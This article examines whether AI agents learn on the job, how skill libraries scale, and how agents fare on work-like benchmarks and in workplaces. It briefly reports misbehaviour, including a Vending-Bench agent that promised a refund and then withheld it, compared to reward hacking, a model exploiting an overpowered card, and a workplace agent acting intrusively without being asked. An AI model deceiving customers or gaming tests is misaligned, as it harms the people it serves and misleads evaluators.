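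Fixed weights have advantages. One copy can serve many customers, and people use the same model that the developer tested. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that a system that learned on the job could pick up dangerous capabilities after release, so the developer would learn less from testing it beforehand.

### Substitutes for learning

The simplest substitute is a long context window. As long as the record fits, the model has the exact wording of every instruction and result. But the usual design compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), a summary of an interview with the podcaster, reports his view that nobody could affordably extend windows from 2 million tokens to 1 billion without a new architecture. With the usual design,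 that window would be 500 times as long and need 250,000 times as many comparisons.

Compaction, one of the two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, summarises old text once the context window is nearly full. METR (2026) used it when asking Claude Opus 4.6 to program simplified versions of two card-based video games, Balatro and Slay the Spire. The model had a budget of 60 million tokens but a window of only 64,000, and compaction ran whenever the window was 75% full. The tester found many missing or broken features, but could play each version for about two hours, mostly as if it were the real game. A summary always leaves something out, and the agent can't be sure what it will need later. These omissions matter less in programming, because the agent can reread the code on disk.

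An agent can also write notes to a file, which remains available after compaction and after the conversation ends. Notes require few resources, and a person can read and correct them. However, they contain only what the agent chose to record, and a wrong note can cause errors in every later session.

With retrieval, the harness keeps the full record outside the context window and lets the agent search it. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature in the company's coding agent, Codex, that lets the model find a requirement or test result in old messages even if its notes left it out. An agent may still fail to search for a requirement if no trace of it remains in the window.

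Many firms now keep skill files, which are written instructions for AI agents. A skill file stores a procedure rather than a history of past work, and only the parts of the procedure that somebody could put into words. Each file also has a name and a short description, which the agent can use to decide whether to open the rest, and some have small programs attached. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that skills help mainly by giving the agent a procedure to follow, whereas saved records of past work often include long detours and failed attempts.

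### Would an employee who never learned be worth keeping?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel argues that the lack of learning on the job is a huge bottleneck, and that it does more than weak reasoning to keep AI from replacing staff. He said he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for his own post-production work. He concluded that large companies are holding back because it is very hard to get humanlike work out of these models, not because their managers are stodgy. He attributed the difficulty to models not becoming more useful through months of correction, as employees do.

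A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new employee makes 20 mistakes a month and each month of correction removes 15% of those that remain, while a model makes 10 every month. The model makes fewer mistakes for the first five months, but after a year of correction the employee makes only about three a month.

Notes and long context may be enough for many jobs, particularly repetitive ones whose lessons fit on a page. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once the technology is ready and he has figured out how to make AI do something, "that's it, it's done". A firm has to train each new employee from the beginning, but it has to find working instructions for an AI only once and can then give them to a thousand copies of the model. Notes and long context are less adequate for work like editing, in which an experienced person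 can often tell that a sentence is wrong before being able to explain why.

The disagreement is partly testable. If notes can substitute for learning, an agent that takes notes should get better at an unfamiliar task with practice.

### Practising a board game

Epoch AI released a test of this on 1 July 2026. In EBR-bench, an agent repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, and can keep notes from one playthrough to the next. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision shouldn't matter much. The agent also gets the rulebook, a card database and a map. Each playthrough covers the first five days of a 20-to-25-day campaign, has 21 objectives and takes a person two to four hours.

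The launch report covered Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model played 10 or 30 times, depending on the setting, and was told that only the last 20% of its playthroughs would count, so it could experiment in the earlier ones. Scores stayed roughly flat across the playthroughs. All three models scored far below an experienced human player, who had completed 20 objectives. When Epoch AI recruited more people later that month, it described a score of 10 as "better than AI".

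These scores weren't terrible for a beginner. Epoch AI guessed that new players would complete between 0 and 8 objectives on their first attempt, usually towards the lower end. Newer models did somewhat better than those of a year earlier because they started with higher scores, not because they learned more.

Much of the problem was fatigue, a mechanic that removes a card from the player's deck for each point taken. The day ends when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 points a round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points a round, which allows only 7.7 rounds, while random play takes 3.5 points and lasts 5.3 rounds. The agents often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles causing the fatigue, and they kept doing this game after game.

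The models also didn't experiment much. The player builds a 24-card deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. The main choices give 32 basic types of deck, but the models used their most frequent type for at least half of their practice games, and in some cases for all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four of its practice games as quickly as possible to get to the ones that counted.

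Epoch AI then gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With the guide, the agents completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Poor note-taking therefore can't have been the whole problem, since they also had trouble acting on good notes. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests the models were better at following specific steps than at applying general advice.

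### What changed by October

The July headline is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's running record, describes a more careful measure of learning:

learning score = best of two games after eight practice games − best of two games without practice

Both halves of the comparison use the best score from two games, so an agent that has practised gets no extra chances at a lucky score. At the end of July, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. The gain of 5 may overstate the improvement because it comes from one of several settings, but successors to the models that learned nothing in the summer were benefiting from practice by the autumn.

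Epoch AI also collected a better human baseline. It recruited 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional networks, paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, and gave them nearly the same interface as the agents. Two dropped out early. The others had varying experience with this game and with games in general, so they don't represent beginners. The best human score so far is a perfect 21. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has reported that leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best.

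Astra's result needs careful interpretation because, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, the model got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it let players bypass much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the test was supposed to measure. An instruction to build the deck around this card fits on one line of a notes file, but judging which obstacles are worth clearing is much harder to write down and closer to what an employee learns over months.

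More memory didn't reliably help either. In August, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of each model's full window. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the 250,000-token limit, a difference of nearly three objectives. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with that limit, and the other three models scored less than five points higher.

Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch AI, thought the test underestimated what agents could learn. It found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether agents manage their own notes, but it agreed that agents might do better under a different design. An employer who cares only about the result could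 follow the auditor's advice.

On this evidence, Patel was right about the models of early summer, but the reply to that argument has since become much stronger. Still, ten playthroughs would take a person only 20 to 40 hours, or about a week of work. Epoch AI found that extending practice to 18 playthroughs made little difference, but it stopped those longer runs in September, so the newest models may benefit more from the extra practice. Months of correction by a manager also differ from a board game, which gives prompt results and has fixed rules. The evidence suggests that models can learn from notes over the equivalent of about a week of human practice, but it doesn't settle whether they can do so over longer periods.

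### Finding the right skill among thousands

An agent or firm that keeps writing down lessons will eventually have a large library of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the bottleneck then moves from acquiring skills to retrieving the right one at the right moment.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured how much this costs. They collected 34,198 skill files from public software projects and gave agents 84 tasks, three times each, under increasingly realistic conditions. Researchers had already written tailored skills for these tasks. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

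| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Tailored skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% |
| Tailored skills, free to choose which to load | 51.2% |
| Tailored skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the whole library, including the tailored skills | 40.1% |
| A search of the library without the tailored skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

At best, skills added 20 percentage points. About 15 of those points disappeared when the agent had to search for skills itself, even though the right ones were in the library. One reason was that the best search method put only about two thirds of the right skills in its top five results. The agent also did not always load the useful skills it was given. When each task came with five skills, some useful and some distracting, only 31% of runs loaded all the useful ones.

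The 55.4% is a generous upper limit, because the tailored skills nearly gave away the answers and a company's own skills will rarely fit a new task so well. For a task that involved identifying days of flooding at river-monitoring stations, the skills included the exact web address for the flood thresholds and code for counting the days.

Another model, Kimi K2.5, lost only 5 points when it had to search, dropping from 38.5% to 33.5%, but it fell to 19.8% when the tailored skills were removed. That is slightly below the 21.8% it scored with no skills at all. Liu and colleagues think weaker models are more likely to follow irrelevant instructions. The 2-point gap is small enough to be chance, but Kimi fairly clearly got no benefit from general-purpose skills.

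Agents can also become less accurate at choosing skills as the library grows. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent chose the right skill 96 to 98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32. Its accuracy fell to 92% with 64 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy reduced the problem, and the size at which accuracy drops depends on how much the skills overlap. Still, the company described in One Useful Thing reportedly has thousands of skills, far beyond the range where a simple list worked well.

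Agents can do worse when given a whole library of skills at once. In *EconSkills* (2026), agents that looked up economic data on live websites succeeded on 28.1% of 360 tasks without skills, but on only 11.4% with the full library of 50 skills in the context window. With five retrieved skills, they succeeded on 28.3%. Those five skills raised success from 44% to 48% on the kinds of tasks the library covered, but lowered it from 16.7% to about 14% on the others. Each condition had just one run per task, so the small differences may be noise, but the drop from loading the whole library is far too large to be noise.

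Better search can solve part of this. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) describes work in which searching the full text of skills improved results, because names and descriptions alone left out useful information. But *Demystifying Agent Skills* found that an agent can open the right skill and still fail because it runs out of time or a piece of software is missing.

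Adding to the harness can make an agent worse at work it could already do, whereas an employee who gets a longer manual doesn't usually forget how to do familiar work. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, which has 802 tasks, adds tools, skills and specialist agents in stages and retests the agent on earlier tasks. In the worst case, the measure of performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7% after the researchers added specialist agents, though the model's weights hadn't changed.

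Liu and colleagues had more success when the agent explored the skills it had found and rewrote them for its task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test with no tailored skills, searching and rewriting together raised Opus 4.6's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. This helped much less when the library contained nothing relevant. A few dozen well-maintained skills are probably more useful to a firm than thousands of untested ones, though newer models may be better at choosing skills than Opus 4.6 was.

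### Changing the weights after release

Continual learning, in the strict sense, means that a model's weights keep changing as it works. The main technical difficulty is that different lessons share the same weights. Take a tiny network with two weights:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. A user then points out that the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training on this correction alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ had no effect on the answer. The new input now gives the right answer, but the old one gives 4, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on both cases together finds weights of 3 and −1, which get both right. A developer can likewise mix old examples into the new training for a large model, but the model has learned an enormous number of things, and somebody has to check that each update hasn't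 damaged them.

A single correction is also very little to train on. Models learn facts reliably in pre-training only when those facts appear many times, while a good employee may need to hear something only once. If every customer's corrections changed the model's weights, the developer would have to keep separate versions for different customers or risk revealing one firm's private information in answers to another.

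Experts disagree about how hard these problems are. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sounded more optimistic in August 2025, saying there was "some evidence" for his view. Both run companies that would profit from a solution. A classification used by Mineault and colleagues still lists lifelong learning among the abilities that AI research has rarely explored. The gains on EBR-bench came from notes and summaries while the weights stayed fixed, so they don't count as progress on this problem.

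For now, models improve mostly when a new version replaces the old one. Epoch AI reports that within months, leading models went from barely beating Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its easiest setting. Customers get this kind of improvement without correcting anything, but the new version starts with no information about their business. They can reuse their notes and skill files with it, but a firm that had trained corrections into the old model's weights would have to repeat the training.

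## Whole jobs and long-running projects

Benchmarks usually test one piece of work at a time, so they don't measure the learning that people do over months in a job. The tasks in a job also depend on one another, and most can't be skipped. An AI system that does nearly all of them very well may still speed up the job much less than its benchmark scores suggest, or be unable to do it alone.

### Why the slowest part matters so much

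Suppose a market report takes a consultant ten hours, and AI makes eight of those hours ten times faster. The eight hours shrink to 48 minutes, but the other two hours stay as they were, so the report now takes 2.8 hours. In general:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of the working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. With f at 0.8 and k at 10, the whole report is finished about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its eight hours of work instantly, the report would be finished 5 times faster. If AI instead took over one more of the ten hours, with k still at 10, the report would be finished 5.3 times faster.

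The formula assumes that somebody does the remaining work, without which there is no report. Economists call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", according to Dadalogue's *The Holy Fuck Gap*.

In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, 2025), Ethan Mollick argues that even slight jaggedness can prevent a very capable system from automating a job. He calls the weak points that hold it back bottlenecks. Some bottlenecks are unrelated to the AI's ability. Even if AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, a clinical trial still needs real patients, who take time to recruit, treat and monitor.

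His best example is a study in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are very thorough summaries of medical research. The work took two days, compared with an estimated 12 work-years by the usual methods, and the model was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, yet an expert still had to deal with them. If chasing missing data had made up 1% of the 12 work-years, the expert would need about 30 working days for it, 15 times as long as the model needed for everything else.

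Bottlenecks can also disappear suddenly. For more than a year, models could summarise a book well but couldn't make good slides about it, because they had to build each slide by writing code. Once Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro could draw a whole slide with readable text, the presentations improved almost at once. Mollick calls a single problem that holds back a whole system a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes. AI companies have a strong reason to work on such problems, so a job that AI has been unable to do for years may change within months.

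The writer Tomas Pueyo goes further and argues that jaggedness will stop mattering once AI's worst skill is better than any person's. That would remove bottlenecks caused by lack of ability, but not others, such as the time it takes to recruit patients for a trial. Pueyo also assumes that every skill will keep improving, while Mollick thinks some weaknesses, such as memory, may be harder to fix than researchers expect.

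### Four tests that resemble work

Most benchmarks leave out the parts of a job most likely to become bottlenecks. Four tests come closer to real work. They range roughly from giving the agent a complete brief to giving it a goal and letting it decide how to pursue it.

| Test | What the agent gets | What the tester measures | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A full brief, often with files, for one piece of work | Whether an expert thinks the result is at least as good as a professional's | Experienced professionals |
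| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files for a whole project | Whether a reasonable client would accept the result | The freelancer who did the project |
| OSWorld 2.0 | A task to carry out in ordinary computer programs | How much of the task the agent completes | None in the latest published comparison |
| Vending-Bench | A small amount of money and a simulated vending machine | How much money the business ends up with | One person, in the first version |

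### GDPval and the cost of checking

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. For example, an account manager at a medical equipment company might have to prepare a quote from a price list. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's version with a professional's without being told which was which.

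At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, but the first results favoured a competitor, which is some evidence that it did so fairly.

These scores don't mean that GPT-5.5 could do 85% of an account manager's job, because the agent gets everything it needs in the prompt and hands in its work once. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software, or knowing things that nobody has written down. They also tested GPT-5 on prompts 42% as long as the originals, which left out details such as where to find the data. It did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GPT-5 is an old model, but newer models' scores on the full prompts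 don't show whether they still have this problem.

The paper also estimates how much time a professional saves by trying the model once and redoing the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

On average, a person needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than a person, so it took about 4.5 minutes, and its work was good enough 39% of the time. If a professional reviews GPT-5's work and does the task themselves when that work isn't good enough, the expected time is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than working without it. Even if the model's work were always good enough, reviewing it would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times.

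This calculation is biased slightly against the model, because companies check people's work too, and reviewers get faster with practice. But it also ignores the harm from terrible mistakes. When experts looked again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic. The graders' instructions defined this as work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real life, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. Catastrophic failures therefore made up at most about one in fifty of all its tasks, which for someone using it for four tasks a week would mean up to about one every three months.

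A newer model isn't always better at this work. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval and rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the older model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra also took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. It may have finished too early, although fewer turns can also mean that a model worked efficiently.

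Office work is messier than these tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law. APEX-Agents tasks take people only about two hours, but the agent has to find the relevant material among duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients. In February 2026 the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The comparison can't show how much the irrelevant files lowered scores, because the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models and the agents had no web access.

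### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid for, mostly collected from freelancers on Upwork. They include making an animated advertisement, designing a ring and drawing up a floor plan. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, but half cost $200 or less. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

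When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By the following summer, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The centre developed the test with Scale AI, whose staff run the human evaluations. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Fable 5. Because the test has only 240 projects, chance could move Fable 5's score by four or five points either way.

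Some of the improvement came from changes to the agents' setup. At launch, agents had $30 to spend on each project. Newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used much the same setup, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the models.

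GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but only 6.3% on the index, even though both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates didn't fall as projects on the index got longer, whereas on GDPval they did, so the index's longer projects can't be the main reason for the gap. Models could finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. This finding is still rough, because GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects.

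The type of work probably matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the index includes a lot of video, design and 3D modelling. Brand and Burnham also point out that the agents worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop, so the agents had to use weaker alternatives. The large gap therefore doesn't only measure how much harder a project is than a task.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the most common problems in failed projects. In 45.6% of them the work looked amateurish, and in 35.7% it was incomplete, such as a video that stopped too early. In 14.8% it was inconsistent, as when a house changed its design from one picture to the next. A project can have more than one of these problems. The figures appear to come from the weaker agents of 2025, so the proportions may have changed. The house example still shows why a project is harder than its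 parts, since each picture could be good on its own.

Some failures are hard to notice. When GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom, it delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a client would discover only by opening the 3D file. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace its human evaluators passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the true rate. The centre thinks the judge failed because, like the agents it was judging, it was bad at using professional software. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to remove the review bottleneck by having one AI check another. The judge did rank the models almost correctly, so it can still be useful for choosing between them.

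### Using a computer, and what partial credit hides

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In September 2026 OpenAI reported scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of tasks that don't need internet access. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, and Sol about 75.

These are partial scores, which give credit for the parts of a task that the agent gets right. An average of 72.6% could mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks and got nothing right on the others, or that it did 72.6% of every task and finished none. The announcement doesn't give the share of tasks finished completely, which is the number an employer needs most. If an agent fills in seven of the ten entries in an expense claim, somebody still has to find out which three are missing.

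The share of tasks a model completes fully can be much lower than its partial score. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that Astra met every criterion in only 31% of attempts. This figure can't be used to estimate how often Astra fully completes tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which is a different test.

The announcement also has no human baseline for OSWorld 2.0. In the original OSWorld from 2024, computer science students completed about 72% of the tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable to Astra's 72.6%, because the tasks are different and the students got no partial credit.

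Results for office software also depend a lot on who runs the test. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier, OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra and 18.1% for Sol. Artificial Analysis reports 69% and 60% on its own version of the test. Both companies found Astra better, but their success rates for it differ by nearly 28 percentage points.

### Running a business for months

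Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, gives an agent much more freedom. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. None of these tasks is difficult, so the test mostly measures whether the agent can keep making sensible decisions for a long time.

In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried it ended with $844. But the model's results varied widely, and in its worst run it didn't sell anything. Agents would act as if a delivery had arrived before it had, fail to restock the machine, and then start behaving strangely. In one run, the model treated its business as closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns had little to do with whether the context window was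 full, so a longer window wouldn't have prevented them.

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, though no person has achieved that in the test. The Claude result is several model generations old.

Profit is a convenient score because nobody has to judge the agent's work. But it rewards behaviour that would get a real shopkeeper into trouble. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, which saved a few dollars. This is much like reward hacking in code.

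### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the idea with real money. In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

Claude did some parts of the job well. It quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a brand of Dutch chocolate milk. It started a service for advance orders after a customer suggested the idea. It also refused to order dangerous items, although employees tried hard to persuade it.

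It was much worse at making money. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner writes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that it sometimes invented the address of its payment account, so customers' money couldn't reach it. When employees asked for cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, it began selling metal objects without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. One customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, but it only promised to keep the request in mind. It also gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended the month with less than $800.

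Claude's discounts are probably more informative than its most famous failure, which was telling an employee that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When an employee pointed out that the discounts made no sense, Claude agreed and announced that it would end them, but it was offering them again within days. A human shopkeeper who couldn't remember last week's decision would have the same problem, even if they were good at single tasks such as finding chocolate milk.

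In December 2025 Anthropic described a second phase, which used newer Claude models and better tools. The agent could now look up what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and search the web properly. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop now rarely had a losing week, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to control discounts, but this helped much less because that agent approved most requests for generous treatment.

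Anthropic changed the models and the tools at the same time, so comparing the two phases can't show how much of the improvement came from the new models. Anthropic thought the procedures helped a lot. They turned part of a vague job into a series of well-specified tasks, which models were already good at. But the models running the shop still made mistakes that no procedure covered. They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a future date for a price fixed in advance, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

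Mineault and colleagues argue that such failures cause trouble out of proportion to their number, because they are unlike the mistakes people make. A manager knows roughly what a new shop assistant might get wrong, and wouldn't think to check whether the assistant had made up a bank account. Mineault and colleagues want AI systems to fail less often and in ways that others can detect and understand.

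### AI research inside the laboratories

The companies that build AI are running the largest experiment in giving it a whole job. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had created an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself judged that it had met this goal, using its own measurements, and added that "people still set our research priorities".

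The details are less impressive than the name. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the successful agent tasks in the range of 4 to 8 hours still needed human intervention. If, hypothetically, 80% of all tasks in that range succeeded, fewer than 40% would have succeeded without help. Interventions vary in size, and answering an agent's question in one line takes much less work than spending an afternoon fixing its experiment. Human interns also need a lot of help, so the name may be quite accurate.

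Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In September it put this share at 26%, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic says its own models made the ratings, and the trouble with AI judges on the Remote Labor Index is a good reason to be careful with the exact number. The trend is probably more reliable, since the AI judge on that index was better at ranking models than at measuring how good they were.

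Even if the 26% is correct, it doesn't mean that research goes 26% faster. If it is a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly, the formula from the beginning of this section would make the whole 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise Claude. Some experiments also have to wait for computers to become available, and better planning can't remove that wait.

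In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) independently tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. This is a good test because the answers weren't available online and the researchers who had worked on the questions could judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

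These findings are compatible with the companies' claims. OpenAI's intern does tasks that somebody has already defined, and Claude is supervised by people who can stop a bad project early. The agents in the case studies had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer, which is much closer to a researcher's whole job. METR's disappointing results with AI-designed tests fit the same pattern.

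Two projects are far too few to estimate how often AI research would be good enough, and Anthropic has released better models since July. The original authors may also have been unusually hard to satisfy, since they had spent months thinking about the same question. The companies' figures cover a large amount of work, but outsiders can't inspect it. It would help a great deal if OpenAI and Anthropic let independent researchers rate a random sample of that work, including failed projects.

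## Managing AI systems as employees

A company that gives part of a job to an AI system has to decide which part, how closely to check the work and who is responsible for the result. Managers already make these decisions about people, using assumptions so reliable that nobody needs to state them. Several of those assumptions fail for AI.

### What managers assume about people

A firm hiring an accountant checks whether candidates know accounting, but not whether they can follow a conversation or notice that a page is missing. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that hiring concentrates on the skills that differ between candidates because nearly all adults share the more basic ones. Managers can't assume that an AI system has the basic skills, even if it does very well on exams.

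Managers also expect workers to ask when they are unsure. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI agent that once shared a colleague's unfinished poster with a team at Google. The agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and cited old or speculative notes without asking whether they still applied. One participant described it as "overconfidently talking about it like it's the law of the land".

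Most employees improve with feedback, but a model with fixed weights keeps a correction only if the harness saves it. One Google participant described telling the agent to respond less often. The agent replied that it would, but the participant didn't know where in its memory the instruction had gone.

Good employees also learn whom to consult, but some AI agents ask the wrong people. The Google agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it didn't distinguish people who belonged to the organisation from people who were working on the problem. One Useful Thing describes a related problem with Claude Tag, a version of Claude that joins a team's Slack channels. When it needs something, it asks whoever started the task, even if somebody else is the right person to ask.

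Finally, an employee who makes a serious mistake may lose a bonus, a reputation or a job, and knowing this makes people careful. Qadri and colleagues point out that accountability at work assumes that people care about their reputation and can feel shame. A manager can cut off an agent's access after a mistake, but the firm still bears the loss.

Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. A firm can write down who decides what, and developers can train models to ask more questions, but better training won't make a model liable for a loss.

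### An AI colleague on more than 20 teams

The Google study is the most detailed account so far of what happens when an agent gets the same access as a human colleague. The agent had its own account, could read chats and documents, and could act without being asked. Over five months, it produced more than 11,000 responses for research, product and technical support teams. Three researchers who hadn't helped build the agent interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026.

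The agent did useful work, such as summarising long discussions, filing bugs and scheduling meetings. When a technical lead asked for a good design document, it found one that an engineer had posted a month earlier and everyone had lost track of. The team approved it. The agent also persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to continue in a side thread, and it found a bug in a way that one user thought no human would have tried.

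The same initiative caused much of the trouble. The agent compared different versions of documents, mistook the changes for contradictions and left so many comments that developers spent part of the next morning dealing with the notifications. It also turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and interrupted a lively debate between two people to propose a meeting that neither wanted and that they then had to decline.

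When the agent reacted to a request for help in the chat, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it and stayed silent, although the agent wasn't helping. Some people felt watched and moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to places the agent couldn't read.

Several of these mistakes come from failing to distinguish what is technically possible from what is welcome. Strict rules only partly solve this. The developers stopped the agent from using information from private conversations in group chats, which protected privacy but kept it from acting on background that a human project manager would have used discreetly.

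The study doesn't show whether the teams got more done, because it relied on users' memories and didn't measure output. The researchers chose participants with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so we can't tell how common each problem was. Four of the 17 participants had used it for only a week. The developers had made this agent unusually forward and sociable, and a quieter one might have caused fewer problems but also found fewer bugs.

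### Matching a profile to a task

If credentials are unreliable, a manager needs another way to decide which tasks to give the system. In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues proposed describing systems and tasks in terms of the same mental abilities and comparing the two.

The researchers started with 18 abilities, such as planning, language and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of view). Two language models rated about 19,500 existing test questions from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability they require. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the others into eight groups. They then used a form of item response theory to estimate each system's level in each group from the questions it got right. In their version, the ability that is weakest relative to a question's demands matters most, so excellent language skills only partly compensate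 for poor planning.

To describe the tasks, 410 employees from six kinds of work chose the five activities that mattered most in their jobs. For each activity, they designed an imaginary robot helper by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. These points become weights that add up to 1, and the system's suitability for the activity is:

log suitability = Σ (weight × ability)

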